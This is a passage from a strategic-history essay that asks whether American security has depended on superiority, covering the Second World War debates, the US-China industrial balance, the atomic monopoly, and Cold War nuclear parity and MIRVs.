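Spykman gave the classic argument that an Axis victory overseas would endanger the United States. He pointed out that Europe, Asia, Africa and Australia together had about seven times the population of the Americas and roughly the same industrial output. If Germany controlled one end of the Old World and Japan the other, they would surround the United States and could use their whole strength against it.

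He expected an invasion of North America to fail, but feared that the United States could be strangled economically. He thought it could probably defend the continent, the Caribbean and northern South America, as long as Brazil let it use bases there, and he ridiculed the idea that German tanks might drive from Buenos Aires to Panama. But Argentina sold its beef and grain to Europe, and Germany could demand a friendly government in return for access to that market. The victors could also cut off raw materials that American arms factories needed. Without allies across the ocean, the United States would have nowhere to land an army and break the blockade, and would face "ultimate defeat" without being invaded.

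This would be coercion over vital interests by the definition of security used here, so showing that Germany lacked ships is not enough to dismiss Spykman's argument. But the war soon tested part of that argument. Japan's conquests in early 1942 cut off about nine-tenths of the American supply of natural rubber. Spykman thought the hemisphere would need ten years to become even modestly self-sufficient, but American synthetic rubber production rose from about 8,000 tons in 1941 to more than 700,000 in 1944. A rich industrial country turned out to be harder to cripple by cutting off its raw materials than he believed, although the effort was costly and not every material has a substitute.

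Russett disputes the premise that Germany would have won. He accepts that the United States should have fought if necessary to stop Hitler from dominating all of Europe, but argues that Hitler's attempt had already failed by the end of 1941. Britain had won the air battle over its own territory, and the Soviet Union had survived the first assault. If the United States had kept sending supplies without fighting, he thinks a long and terrible war would probably have ended in stalemate, with Germany holding most of the continent west of the Soviet border. Germans would have made up only about a quarter of that empire's population. Britain and the Soviet Union would have remained independent, and the United States could still have intervened if either looked likely to fall.

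Harrison's figures make the stalemate plausible but far from certain. Without the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union produced $627 billion in 1942, and the European Axis, including occupied France, produced $705 billion. Adding Canada, Australia and the other British dominions at their prewar level makes the two sides roughly equal. Russett also relied partly on older research that described Germany as only half mobilised for war in these years. Harrison says this now appears wrong, and that Germany had little slack left in its civilian economy. If Germany was already making a serious effort in 1941, a Soviet recovery without American help looks less likely. Russett concedes that nobody in Washington could have relied on the Soviet victory at Stalingrad.

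His case also assumes that America was arming heavily, at perhaps 8 to 10 per cent of national income, and sending large amounts of aid. It therefore suggests that the United States could have used its industry to preserve a balance of power in Europe without defeating every rival, not that productive capacity was unimportant. Both writers think a single hostile power controlling Eurasia would have been dangerous, but neither thinks an enemy army was about to cross the Atlantic. Their view is closer to Morgenthau's explanation of American safety than to the official one.

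### American and Chinese industry today

China now has the larger industrial base. It produces a little under 30 per cent of the world's manufactures by value added, and the United States about 17 per cent. The difference is greatest in shipbuilding. In 2025 Chinese yards completed more than half of the world's new commercial tonnage, while American yards have built about 0.1 per cent in recent years. China's navy has more than 370 ships and submarines, compared with just under 300 in the American navy, though the American ships are larger on average.

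Chinese companies also make most of the world's small commercial drones, and many of the motors, batteries and magnets used in drones made elsewhere. In November 2025 the secretary of the US Army, Daniel Driscoll, said the army was buying about 50,000 drones a year and wanted at least a million within two or three years. Ukraine was already making millions a year. American factories made about 14,000 standard 155-millimetre artillery shells a month before Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022. In 2025 they made about 40,000 a month, short of the army's goal of 100,000. China does not publish comparable figures for munitions, so nobody outside its government can state the ratio of Chinese to American output with confidence.

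Scholars disagree about how much of this amounts to military power. Lind (2024) places Beckley among those who think the United States will remain the only superpower, and cites Øystein Tunsjø for the view that there are again two. The answer depends heavily on how one converts Chinese prices into dollars. According to H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 11-11 on Unrivaled*, the International Monetary Fund announced in 2014 that China's economy had become larger than America's by purchasing power, which adjusts for the lower cost of goods in China. On the fund's estimates for 2025, Beckley's index makes the United States about ten times as strong as China at market exchange rates, but only a little more than twice as strong by purchasing power. His study of battles, however, implies that Chinese forces will fight better as China grows richer. He warned in 2010 that the American lead in conventional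 forces might shrink faster than people expected.

China overtook the United States in manufacturing around 2010, and no state has attacked the United States on a large scale since. This suggests that American security does not require the largest industrial base, although sixteen years is a short period and nuclear weapons could explain the lack of an attack just as well. Still, China's shipyards alone do not make an invasion of California feasible. In 1944 the Allies had the output of American shipyards and a base just over twenty miles from France, and crossing the English Channel was still difficult.

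The consequences would be more serious in a long war in the western Pacific, where China could replace lost ships and drones faster than the United States could. The United States would then be in roughly the position of Japan and Germany in 1941, relying on better weapons and an early victory against an opponent with more factories. But China's lead in manufacturing is far smaller than the American lead over Japan was, and the United States could draw on the industry of Japan, South Korea and Europe, which together with its own exceeds China's. Those allies would have to agree to take part, and shipyards in Japan and South Korea are within range of Chinese missiles. Computing power for AI is now an industrial resource too, but it cannot replace lost ships.

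Time is the other constraint. In 1940 the United States had idle factories, unemployed workers and more than eighteen months before anyone attacked it. In January 2026 Lockheed Martin and the Pentagon agreed to raise production of the main Patriot interceptor missile from about 600 to 2,000 a year over seven years.

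## The atomic monopoly, 1945 to 1953

For four years after August 1945, the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons. It has never had a more complete technological lead. During those years, no state attacked the United States, but the Soviet Union tightened its hold on Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin.

### The size and length of the lead

The table's American figures up to 1952 are the official count, which the US Department of Energy released in 1993. The Soviet figures are rough outside estimates from CNDP's *Global Nuclear Stockpiles, 1945-2009*, whose American totals are higher than the official ones. A megaton is the explosive force of a million tons of TNT.

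| Year | US warheads | US total yield (megatons) | Soviet warheads | Event |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1945 | 2 | 0.04 | 0 | First American test, July |
| 1946 | 9 | 0.18 | 0 | Baruch Plan, June |
| 1947 | 13 | 0.26 | 0 | |
| 1948 | 50 | 1.25 | 0 | Berlin blockade begins, June |
| 1949 | 170 | 4.19 | 1 | First Soviet test, August |
| 1950 | 299 | 9.53 | 5 | Korean War begins, June |
| 1951 | 438 | 35.25 | 25 | |
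| 1952 | 841 | 49.95 | 50 | First American thermonuclear test, November |
| 1953 | over 1,000 | – | 120 | First Soviet thermonuclear test, August |

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years and six weeks after the first American test. This ended the American monopoly, but the United States still had the lead. The Soviet arsenal reached about 50 weapons in 1952, as many as the United States had in 1948, so the Soviet Union was still roughly four years behind in numbers.

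The gap in thermonuclear weapons is harder to measure. These weapons, also called hydrogen bombs, use an atomic explosion to set off nuclear fusion and can be hundreds of times more powerful than the Hiroshima bomb. The device the United States tested in November 1952 yielded about 10 megatons, more than the combined yield of the American stockpile in 1950. The Soviet test followed in August 1953, "a scant nine months" later, according to CIA historians quoted in the Wilson Center's *The CIA and the Soviet Heavy Water Project*. But the Soviet device used a different design and yielded only about 0.4 megatons. The Soviet Union did not test a bomb built on the American principle until November 1955, three years after the United States. However, the first American device weighed about 80 tons, too much for any aircraft to carry, while a Soviet bomber could have dropped the Soviet one.

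### Why the forecasts were wrong

American intelligence expected the monopoly to last much longer than it did, as Steury (2005) recounts in *How the CIA Missed Stalin's Bomb*. In October 1946 CIA analysts expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953. Their estimates became more precise but less accurate as they studied the question further. In December 1947 they doubted that the Soviet Union could produce a bomb before 1953. In July 1948 the agency's director, Roscoe Hillenkoetter, sent President Harry Truman an *Estimate of the Status of the Russian Atomic Energy Project*, which gave mid-1953 as the most probable date and mid-1950 as "remotely possible". Analysts repeated those dates on 24 August 1949, five days before the first Soviet test.

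On 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet atomic test, the CIA repeated its earlier estimates of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb. An American weather plane flying from Japan to Alaska had already picked up radioactive debris from the test on 3 September (Burr 2009), and other parts of the government were confirming the explosion. Truman announced it on 23 September.

Analysts' main error was to underestimate how much uranium the Soviet Union could obtain. The United States and Britain had bought up most of the world's known high-grade ore, and Western governments restricted exports of equipment for processing it. Analysts assumed that these controls were working. They also relied on prewar geological surveys, which showed little good ore in the Soviet Union. Soviet engineers were making do with poorer ore, which often contained as little as 1 or 2 per cent uranium.

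The CIA had evidence of this. In January 1947 a source in a chemical works at Bitterfeld, in the Soviet zone of Germany, reported that the plant was shipping 30 tons of very pure calcium a month to the Soviet Union. The United States made 3 to 5 tons a year. Calcium that pure was used only in the nuclear industry, to extract uranium metal from ore, and the shipments implied that Soviet factories could be making up to 60 tons of uranium a month. Analysts calculated that the known ore reserves could not support a programme of that size, and they trusted the reserve figure over the calcium evidence. Steury adds that they based their timetable on the American project, although Soviet scientists knew from the start that a bomb would work and had information from spies. Burr estimates that espionage saved the Soviets a year or two.

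The most probable date was therefore wrong by almost four years. The error matters because any strategy of using a lead before it runs out requires knowing roughly when it will end. American officials found it very hard to see evidence that their own controls had failed.

### Whether the bomb protected Western Europe

Churchill gave the best-known argument for the monopoly in a speech in Boston in March 1949. He was certain that without the American bomb, Europe would already have fallen to communism and London would have been under bombardment. The conventional balance made this plausible. The American armed forces shrank from 12 million people in 1945 to about 1.5 million in 1947. The first American plan for war with the Soviet Union, drafted in 1946, assumed that American troops would withdraw from continental Europe and that bombers would attack Soviet industry from Britain, Egypt and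 India. The monopoly also let Western European governments spend money on reconstruction that might otherwise have gone to armies.

American officials shared Churchill's view up to a point. In April 1950 a group led by Paul Nitze, the State Department's head of policy planning, completed a strategy review for the National Security Council that became known as NSC-68. NSC-68 judged that America's ability to retaliate was "probably adequate" for the moment to deter a deliberate Soviet attack on the United States or its allies. But it doubted that bombing could stop the Soviet army from occupying Western Europe if war came, so the bomb's value lay in the damage it would do to the Soviet Union afterwards.

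The bomb may not have prevented a Soviet invasion of Western Europe, because Stalin may never have intended one. Historians have not found a Soviet plan from these years to conquer Western Europe that he abandoned because of the bomb. The Soviet Union had just lost more than 20 million people, and an invasion would have meant another long war, this time against the United States and its economic strength. According to Steury, the most consistent theme of CIA analysis at the time was that Soviet moves, however menacing individually, were unlikely to lead to an attack on the West, and later research has borne this out. The bomb probably did reassure Western Europeans, who could not be sure of Stalin's intentions, and that reassurance had some value even if the danger was small.

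The monopoly's contribution to the safety of the United States itself is even harder to isolate. Until 1949 the Soviet Union had no atomic bomb and no bomber that could reach most American cities and return, so distance alone could explain why it did not attack.

### Berlin, China and Korea

In June 1948 Stalin closed the roads, railways and canals into the western half of Berlin, hoping to stop the United States, Britain and France from creating a West German state. The atomic monopoly did not deter him. Truman responded by flying in food and coal. He also sent to Britain 60 B-29 bombers, the type that had bombed Hiroshima, although these aircraft were not equipped to carry atomic bombs. Soviet forces did not shoot down the transports, and Stalin lifted the blockade in May 1949 without getting what he wanted.

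Each government left the other to decide whether to fire first over Berlin, and neither did. The atomic bomb can't be the whole reason, because only the United States had it. Fear of atomic war may explain Soviet restraint, but Truman was just as careful. When General Lucius Clay, the American commander in Germany, proposed sending an armed convoy up the motorway to Berlin, Washington refused because the Soviet army around the city was far larger.

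The communist victory in China in 1949 is a less direct test, because Truman never threatened to use the bomb to prevent it. Peasant armies offered few targets for it, and he had concluded that no commitment the American public would accept could save the Nationalist government. Still, a country of more than 500 million people changed sides during the monopoly, and American officials considered this a serious loss.

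Korea provides better evidence for the official view that rivals become more dangerous as a lead shrinks. North Korea invaded the South in June 1950, ten months after the Soviet test, and Burr writes that the bomb emboldened Stalin to support the plan. He cites the historian Evgueni Bajanov, who found that Stalin had become more confident in the strength of the communist bloc, but also for other reasons, including the communist victory in China and signs that Washington would not fight in Asia. The United States still had about 300 bombs to the Soviet Union's five. That advantage did not deter an invasion by a Soviet ally, and it is unclear how much larger it would have needed to be.

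China entered the Korean War in the autumn of 1950 without nuclear weapons and drove American troops out of North Korea. On 30 November Truman told reporters that using the bomb had always been under consideration. This alarmed the British prime minister, Clement Attlee, enough to bring him to Washington within days, but the Chinese army kept advancing. Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in 1953, later credited his hints that he might use nuclear weapons with producing the armistice that July. The hints may never have reached Beijing clearly, and by then Stalin had died and his successors wanted the war to end.

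### Why the monopoly gave so little leverage

For most of the period, the United States could not have carried out a large atomic attack. In 1948 the Air Force had about 30 bombers adapted to carry atomic bombs, and a team of about 40 people needed about two days to assemble one bomb. By June 1950 the Air Force had more than 260 suitable aircraft.

American commanders did not expect an atomic attack on the Soviet Union to win a war. In May 1949 a committee of officers reported to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, on a plan to bomb seventy Soviet cities. The plan required 133 atomic bombs, more than twice as many as existed when it was drafted. The committee found that the attack would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry, but would not break the population's will and might unite it behind the government (Gentile, *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*,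 2000). It expected up to 2.7 million deaths, perhaps a tenth of the Soviet deaths in the war with Germany, in which the Soviet Union had not surrendered. Holloway, a historian of the Soviet nuclear programme, notes that the chiefs adopted the committee's conclusion in their next emergency war plan, which assumed that the attack would not defeat the Soviet Union.

American leaders also had doubts about using the bomb. Truman told advisers in July 1948 that it was not an ordinary military weapon, because it killed women and children, and he kept the stockpile in civilian hands. Nitze's group wrote that the country was "not prepared to threaten the use of our present atomic superiority" to force the Soviet Union into agreements. Because the government had already decided against making that threat, it could win few concessions through its atomic superiority.

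According to Holloway's *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), Stalin expected the Americans to use the bomb to extract concessions and thought that giving way once would invite more demands, so he made a show of being unimpressed. The American secretary of state, James Byrnes, went to a meeting of foreign ministers in London in September 1945 hoping that the bomb would make his Soviet counterpart, Vyacheslav Molotov, easier to deal with. Molotov joked about whether Byrnes had an atomic bomb in his pocket, and the meeting ended without agreement. A year later Stalin told a journalist that atomic bombs were meant to frighten people with weak nerves and that there were too few of them to decide a war.

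Holloway concludes that the monopoly made the Soviet Union more cautious about using force but also less willing to compromise. The Berlin blockade fits this conclusion well, since Stalin kept up the pressure for almost a year without opening fire.

### The Baruch Plan

In June 1946 the United States offered to give up its atomic monopoly. The financier Bernard Baruch presented an American plan for international control of atomic energy to a new United Nations commission. He had taken most of it from a study directed by Dean Acheson, then a senior State Department official, and David Lilienthal, who had run a public power company.

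The Acheson-Lilienthal Report concluded that inspection alone would fail. A country that ran its own uranium plants could always divert a little material, and inspectors would have to prove that it had done so. The report proposed that an international authority own the world's uranium mines and operate every plant capable of making bomb material, leaving only safer work, such as research, to national governments. Any country caught running such a plant by itself would be in breach of the treaty, whatever it claimed the plant was for. The authority would also spread its plants among many countries, so that a government that seized the ones on its territory would gain no great advantage and other governments would have time to respond before it could build bombs. Baruch added automatic punishment for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto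 to escape it.

The plan was to take effect in stages. Countries would first open their territory to a survey of raw materials, and control would then extend to the plants. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its existing ones only after the system was working, on a schedule that Baruch did not specify.

The Soviet Union objected mainly to that order. It would have had to reveal its mines and laboratories and abandon its own project at the start, while the Americans kept their bombs until the end. If the arrangement broke down halfway, the United States would still have a stockpile and know how to add to it. Five days after Baruch spoke, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse. All countries would first ban the weapon and destroy existing bombs within three months, then work out controls. The Americans saw that they would give up their only advantage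 for a promise that nobody could verify. In July, while the talks continued, the US Navy tested two atomic bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific.

The commission approved the American plan in December by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan went no further. Moscow also objected to losing its veto, and to an authority on which countries friendly to the United States would have a majority. NSC-68 argued that the deepest obstacle was inspection, because the Soviet system could not survive in its existing form if foreigners could travel and look wherever they liked. It recognised that the two sides would make unequal sacrifices, with the United States giving up more weapons and the Soviet Union more secrecy.

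A better order of steps might not have saved the plan. In August 1945 Stalin had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and Holloway argues that he would have wanted one even if the Americans had told him about theirs during the war. Delay also made agreement harder. NSC-68 pointed out that every addition to the Soviet stock of bomb material increased the amount that Moscow could hide from inspectors. Once Soviet engineers knew how to make a bomb, a violation would also give less warning than the planners of 1946 had counted on.

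### Preventive war

Another option was to attack the Soviet Union before the monopoly ended. The philosopher Bertrand Russell favoured threatening the Soviet Union with war to make it accept international control. Churchill said in October 1948 that the West should press for a settlement while it alone had the bomb.

Some American officials argued for preventive war. According to Gentile, General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, taught that destroying an enemy's growing air force was an act of defence. After he recommended a preventive attack in a 1950 interview, the Air Force chief of staff removed him from his post. That August, Navy Secretary Francis Matthews said publicly that the United States should be willing to start a war "to compel cooperation for peace". Truman rejected the idea and wrote in his memoirs, "You don't 'prevent' anything by war except peace."

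Gentile uses the word "preventive" broadly. In 1947, the official board evaluating the Bikini tests proposed that the country be ready to strike before an enemy could do serious damage, and the Joint Chiefs passed this on to Truman with the relevant paragraphs in brackets. The proposal could mean bombing an air force that was about to take off, which is easier to justify than attacking a country because it will be stronger in five years. Nitze's group made the same distinction, allowing for a first strike if a Soviet attack was under way or imminent and ruling out war otherwise.

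Their reasons were mostly practical. They expected that an atomic attack would not make the Soviet government surrender, and that its army could still take most of Europe and Asia. The long war that followed would ruin the countries the United States wanted to protect. They also thought that many Americans would find a surprise attack repugnant, and that Western Europeans would be even less likely to consider it just. By their reasoning, a much more powerful arsenal would have removed the first objection but not the others.

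The historian Marc Trachtenberg showed in "A 'Wasting Asset'" (winter 1988–89) that such thinking was common well beyond a few outspoken officers. Between 1949 and 1954, officials worried that the American advantage was running out and asked what they should do before it was gone. Trachtenberg argued that this fear made policy more cautious in 1950, when the United States was not ready for a general war, and bolder by 1953, when rearmament had made its position much stronger. In September 1953 Eisenhower wondered in a memorandum whether an endless arms race might one day oblige the country to start a war at the best moment it could choose. His administration formally rejected preventive war at the end of 1954.

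Jervis, Betts and colleagues (2012), in *Roundtable, Volume IV, No. 1*, reviewed a later collection of Trachtenberg's essays that returns to the subject. Betts praised Trachtenberg for admitting that the evidence had changed his mind about how widespread preventive-war motives were. But he thought Trachtenberg gave too little weight to the difference between forestalling an imminent attack and preventing a future one, and was perhaps too sympathetic to the logic of the second. Jervis doubted that leaders are as consistent as Trachtenberg portrays them, since they often improvise under pressure. Officials plainly discussed preventive war a good deal, but it is uncertain how close they came to choosing it. At the least, the lead made American leaders anxious, because they could see it ending.

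### NSC-68 and superior strength

After the Soviet atomic test, Truman asked for the review that produced NSC-68, one of the most influential statements of the claim that American security depends on supremacy. The American policy of containment aimed to block Soviet expansion by means short of war. Nitze's group wrote that "without superior aggregate military strength, in being and readily mobilizable," containment was "no more than a policy of bluff". NSC-68 counted the strength of dependable allies towards that total, so it did not call for the United States to outmatch every rival alone.

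By NSC 68's own figures, the West already had superior productive capacity. The United States and its European allies produced $334 billion a year and the Soviet bloc $86 billion. The United States made 80 million tons of steel, and the Soviet Union planned to make 25 million. But the Soviet armed forces used nearly twice as much steel as the American ones did, and the West lacked forces ready to fight. Without them, NSC 68 argued, the United States would have to choose between total war over a small Soviet advance and no response at all. That dilemma helps explain why the atomic monopoly had been so hard to use.

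Truman approved the recommended build-up only after North Korea invaded South Korea. The defence budget then tripled, according to James Graham Wilson's *America's Cold Warrior* (2024). Nitze's group had named 1954 as the year of greatest danger because they feared that by then Soviet bombers might be able to destroy American ones in a surprise attack, and that two large atomic arsenals might become "an incitement to war". No attack came that year. People who credit supremacy can cite the build-up, but the group also recommended air defences and other measures to protect the American ability to retaliate, which would have helped to deter an attack even without superior numbers.

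NSC 68 predicted that if the United States developed a thermonuclear weapon first, it would for a time be able to put more pressure on the Soviet Union. The United States did develop one first, and tested it in November 1952. Nine months later the Soviet Union had its own, and the Korean War had ended close to the line where it began.

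## Missiles, nuclear superiority and parity, 1957 to 1979

In 1957 the United States had more than 5,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union had several hundred. By 1979 the two arsenals were about the same size, and either country could destroy the other no matter which struck first. If nuclear superiority had kept Americans safe, they should have become noticeably less safe as it disappeared.

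### Sputnik and the missile gap

In August 1957 the Soviet Union tested the first intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), a rocket that could carry a warhead from one continent to another in about half an hour. In October it used the same type of rocket to launch Sputnik, the first artificial satellite. Nobody had a defence against such missiles, and the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, boasted that his factories were turning them out like sausages.

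American intelligence agencies had expected the first Soviet atomic bomb years later than it came, but they overestimated how quickly the Soviet Union would deploy ICBMs. In early 1960 they projected that it would have 140 to 200 ICBMs on launchers by mid-1961. John F. Kennedy made the "missile gap" an issue in his presidential campaign that year. In September 1961 the agencies cut their estimate to between 10 and 25 launchers, according to the U.S. State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). They now thought that Soviet leaders had built only a few of the first ICBMs because the model was too cumbersome to deploy widely, and had waited for a better one. Air Force intelligence dissented, estimating about 50.

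The missile gap actually favoured the United States. *Penetrating the Iron Curtain*, a history by Bird and Bird for the CIA, attributes the mistaken belief in a Soviet lead to Soviet secrecy and boasting, poor intelligence, biased analysis and the real success of the Soviet tests. It credits spy planes and the first photographic satellites with correcting the mistake. The CIA's *Intelligence Aspects of the "Missile Gap"* (1968) adds that people had publicly compared what the Soviet Union might build with what the United States planned to build.

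The scare still had lasting effects. According to Bird and Bird, it led Washington to simultaneously start or speed up about a dozen programmes for attacking the Soviet Union. In 1967 the defence secretary, Robert McNamara, said the American advantage in warheads had become larger than the government had planned or needed. With better information about Soviet plans, he said, the country would have built less. He also thought the Soviet build-up then under way was partly a response to the American one.

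### The Cuban missile crisis

The new estimate briefly made American superiority look usable. During the 1961 crisis over Berlin, members of Kennedy's staff studied a surprise attack on the small Soviet force. They could not guarantee that it would destroy every Soviet weapon, and Kennedy did not pursue the idea. In October his deputy defence secretary, Roswell Gilpatric, announced that the United States could do at least as much damage after absorbing a Soviet attack as the Soviet Union could do by striking first.

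The following summer Khrushchev began shipping missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion and to make up for his shortage of ICBMs. The launchers he planned to put there would have roughly doubled the number of Soviet land-based launchers that could hit the United States. American superiority was one of his reasons for sending the missiles, and it did not deter him.

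When American aircraft photographed the Soviet missile sites in Cuba in October 1962, the United States could deliver about 3,500 warheads to the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union could deliver at most a few hundred to the United States, many of them on bombers that would have had to get through air defences. Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, and on 28 October Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles. In return, Kennedy promised not to invade Cuba and secretly agreed to withdraw American missiles from Turkey.

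Preble and Ruiz (2026), in *Why Strategic Superiority (Still) Doesn’t Matter*, complain that people who credit superiority with the outcome of the Cuban missile crisis leave out the concessions the stronger side made. Participants in the crisis disagreed about how much superiority mattered. On the first day, Kennedy remarked that it made no difference whether the missile that blew you up came from the Soviet Union or from ninety miles away. McNamara and five other Kennedy advisers wrote in 1982 that the crisis showed how little superiority counts against an enemy able to retaliate. Paul Nitze, who had led the drafting of NSC-68, thought that superiority had been important.

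The United States also had overwhelming conventional forces around Cuba, and Khrushchev could not have held the island against them. In Berlin, the Soviets had the local advantage. East Germany built a wall across the city in August 1961, with Soviet backing, and the United States did not try to knock it down. The nuclear balance was much the same in both crises, which suggests that local forces mattered more. *Threading the Needle* (2025) similarly argues, more generally, that a nuclear state can sometimes coerce another by threatening a limited conventional victory, but that such opportunities should be rare and nuclear superiority plays only a limited role.

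### Parity, the ABM Treaty and SALT I

After the Cuban missile crisis, a senior Soviet diplomat, Vasily Kuznetsov, told an American negotiator that the United States would never be able to do this to his country again. The Soviet Union then carried out a build-up, much of which it had already planned. The U.S. State Department has published a later estimate that the Soviet Union had 205 to 235 ICBM launchers in mid-1964. The Soviet total passed the American total around 1969.

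The table's missile counts for 1972 and 1979 come from the arms control agreements of those years, and the 1972 Soviet figures include launchers still under construction. The warhead counts are approximate and cover only weapons that could reach the other country's territory.

| | US 1962 | USSR 1962 | US 1972 | USSR 1972 | US 1979 | USSR 1979 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ICBM launchers | about 180 | about 40 | 1,054 | 1,618 | 1,054 | 1,398 |
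| Submarine missile launchers | over 100 | under 100 | 656 | 740 | 656 | 950 |
| Strategic warheads | 3,500 | a few hundred | 5,700 | 2,500 | 9,200 | 5,000 |

The United States still had more warheads than the Soviet Union in 1979, but that lead no longer protected it from retaliation. Parity here means that neither side could expect to disarm the other, whether or not they had equal numbers of warheads.

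In May 1972 President Richard Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, signed two agreements at the end of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks, known as SALT I. The Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed each country two sites with 100 interceptors apiece, and the two governments reduced this to one site in 1974. By signing, both governments agreed to leave nearly all of their people exposed to the other's missiles, so that defences on one side would not prompt more missiles on the other. When McNamara had urged limits on defences in 1967, the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, had angrily replied that defence was moral and attack immoral.

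The second agreement froze the number of missile launchers for five years. It allowed the Soviet Union more launchers than the United States, and critics in the Senate objected strongly. Nixon accepted the difference partly because the United States had more bombers and a technical lead that the agreement did not limit.

### Ten warheads on one missile

That lead was in multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile send warheads to several targets. The United States put them into service in June 1970 on the Minuteman III, which carried three, and in 1971 on the Poseidon submarine missile, which usually carried ten. Officials had wanted them mainly to overwhelm Soviet missile defences. After the ABM Treaty restricted those defences, the United States kept installing MIRVs because the extra warheads covered more targets without the cost of more missiles.

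MIRVs also increased the advantage of striking first. Planners usually aim two warheads at each silo in case one fails. If two countries each have 100 single-warhead missiles in silos, an attacker that fires its whole force can hit only 50 silos, which leaves the enemy with 50 missiles. If each missile carries ten warheads, the attacker can hit all 100 silos with 20 missiles and keep the other 80. The side that waits may lose all its silo-based missiles, so in a crisis each government has a reason to fire first and knows that the other does too.

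A real attack would probably not destroy every silo. Suppose each of the two warheads aimed at a silo had an independent 80 per cent chance of destroying it. On average, 4 of the 100 enemy missiles would survive, with 40 warheads between them, and submarines at sea would carry more. For missiles in silos, MIRVs made firing first better than waiting, but the attacker could still be hit by the surviving warheads.

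In April 1970 the Senate voted 72 to 6 for a resolution urging a halt. The two governments discussed a MIRV ban at SALT, but their proposals failed much as the Baruch Plan had. The United States wanted to stop testing and to put inspectors on Soviet soil. The Soviet Union had not yet tested a MIRV, so a test ban would have kept it permanently behind. It proposed to ban production but allow tests, which would have let it catch up while the Americans had no way to check its factories.

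Soviet engineers tested their first MIRVs in 1973 and began deploying them around the end of 1974, about four and a half years after the United States. Soviet missiles were bigger than American ones and could carry more warheads. The largest, the SS-18, eventually carried ten, and the Soviet Union had 308 of these missiles. Hitting all 1,054 American silos with two warheads each would take 2,108 warheads, and the SS-18s alone could carry 3,080. By the late 1970s American critics of arms control were warning of a "window of vulnerability" in which a Soviet first strike could use MIRVs, which the United States had introduced, to destroy most American land-based missiles.

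Henry Kissinger, Nixon's national security adviser, told reporters in December 1974, "I wish I had thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. His regret does not prove that American restraint would have prevented such a world, since Soviet engineers might have developed MIRVs anyway. But the American lead in testing gave the United States the best position it would have to bargain for a ban, and that lead lasted only about five years. The United States finished removing the extra warheads from its silo missiles in 2014.

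### The theory of the nuclear revolution

Jervis argued that extra weapons add little security under mutual vulnerability, a view scholars call the theory of the nuclear revolution. The political scientist Charles Glaser also defends it. *Just Like Yesterday?* (2023), a review of four books on the subject, describes the impossibility of military victory as the basis of the theory. If the theory is right, nuclear states should rarely fight each other, have little need for arms races or preventive attacks on rising rivals, and depend less on allies and strategic territory.

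When neither side can win, the outcome of a dispute depends on which side cares more. Jervis argued that this usually favours the side defending what it already has, because people fight harder to keep something than to acquire it. On this view, parity should not have endangered the United States, which was mostly defending the existing order in Europe and East Asia.

Keir Lieber and Daryl Press, in *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), reply that mutual vulnerability was never so secure, because the survivability of each arsenal rose and fell with technology. In the 1970s American microphones on the sea floor could track noisy Soviet submarines, so missiles at sea were not always hidden, and better guidance made silos easier to hit. Lieber and Press add that improved sensors and artificial intelligence are eroding survivability again. They also argue that a small arsenal discourages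 attack in peacetime but, once war starts, gives the enemy a strong motive to destroy it before its owner can use it.

Another of the four books, by Brendan Green, uses declassified records of the Nixon, Ford and Carter administrations to show that officials competed hard for nuclear advantages when, according to the theory, they had no reason to. *Just Like Yesterday?* reports that these critics accept that major war between nuclear states is less likely, and that they do not claim a disarming strike would have been easy or attractive. Their evidence is strongest against the belief that mutual vulnerability is permanent, and weaker as a case for superiority, because the governments that sought an advantage might have been mistaken about its value.

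Matthew Kroenig argues that superiority could matter even if both sides are vulnerable. He starts from brinkmanship, in which each side in a crisis raises the risk of nuclear war until one gives way. Suppose country A would lose 20 cities in a nuclear war, country B would lose 100, and each values the disputed prize as much as one city. A should accept a risk of war of up to 1 in 20 for the prize, and B only 1 in 100, so B should back down first.

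The argument depends on leaders treating the loss of 20 cities as much more tolerable than the loss of 100, and on their knowing roughly how many they would lose. Kennedy's remark about Cuba suggests that he did not think this way. Preble and Ruiz also say that Kroenig contradicts himself by praising attacks on enemy weapons while measuring the harm of war in deaths. That objection is weak, because destroying enemy missiles is an obvious way to reduce deaths at home. Their better objection is that the other side will respond by protecting its missiles or building more, as the Soviet Union did after 1962.

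In July 1974 Kissinger asked what in the name of God strategic superiority was, and what anyone could do with it. He later attributed the question to fatigue and exasperation. He worried more about Europe than Jervis did. The United States had promised to use nuclear weapons if the Soviet Union overran its allies, and under parity, keeping that promise meant risking Soviet retaliation against American cities. In Brussels in 1979 he told Europeans to stop asking for assurances that the United States could not mean, or should not want to carry out. Preble and Ruiz limit their case to deterring attacks on a country's own territory, so it does not address his concern about defending allies.

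### Two statistical tests

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, tested whether nuclear superiority helps states win crises. He studied the 20 crises between 1945 and 2001 in which nuclear states faced each other. He counted each pair of opponents twice, once from each side, which gave him 52 observations. For each, he recorded whether the state had more warheads than its opponent and whether it achieved its main goals. He found "a powerful relationship between nuclear superiority and victory", even after allowing for factors such as conventional strength.

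Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013), in *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, studied more than 200 compellent threats made since 1918. A compellent threat is meant to make an opponent change something, such as by giving up territory, while a deterrent threat is meant only to keep it from acting. Nuclear states succeeded with 20 per cent of their compellent threats and other states with more than 30 per cent. Having more nuclear weapons than the target did not help either. They explain that nuclear weapons are useless for seizing land intact and that using them would provoke a huge backlash. A country demanding something it has long lived without can rarely convince anyone that it would accept that backlash to get it.

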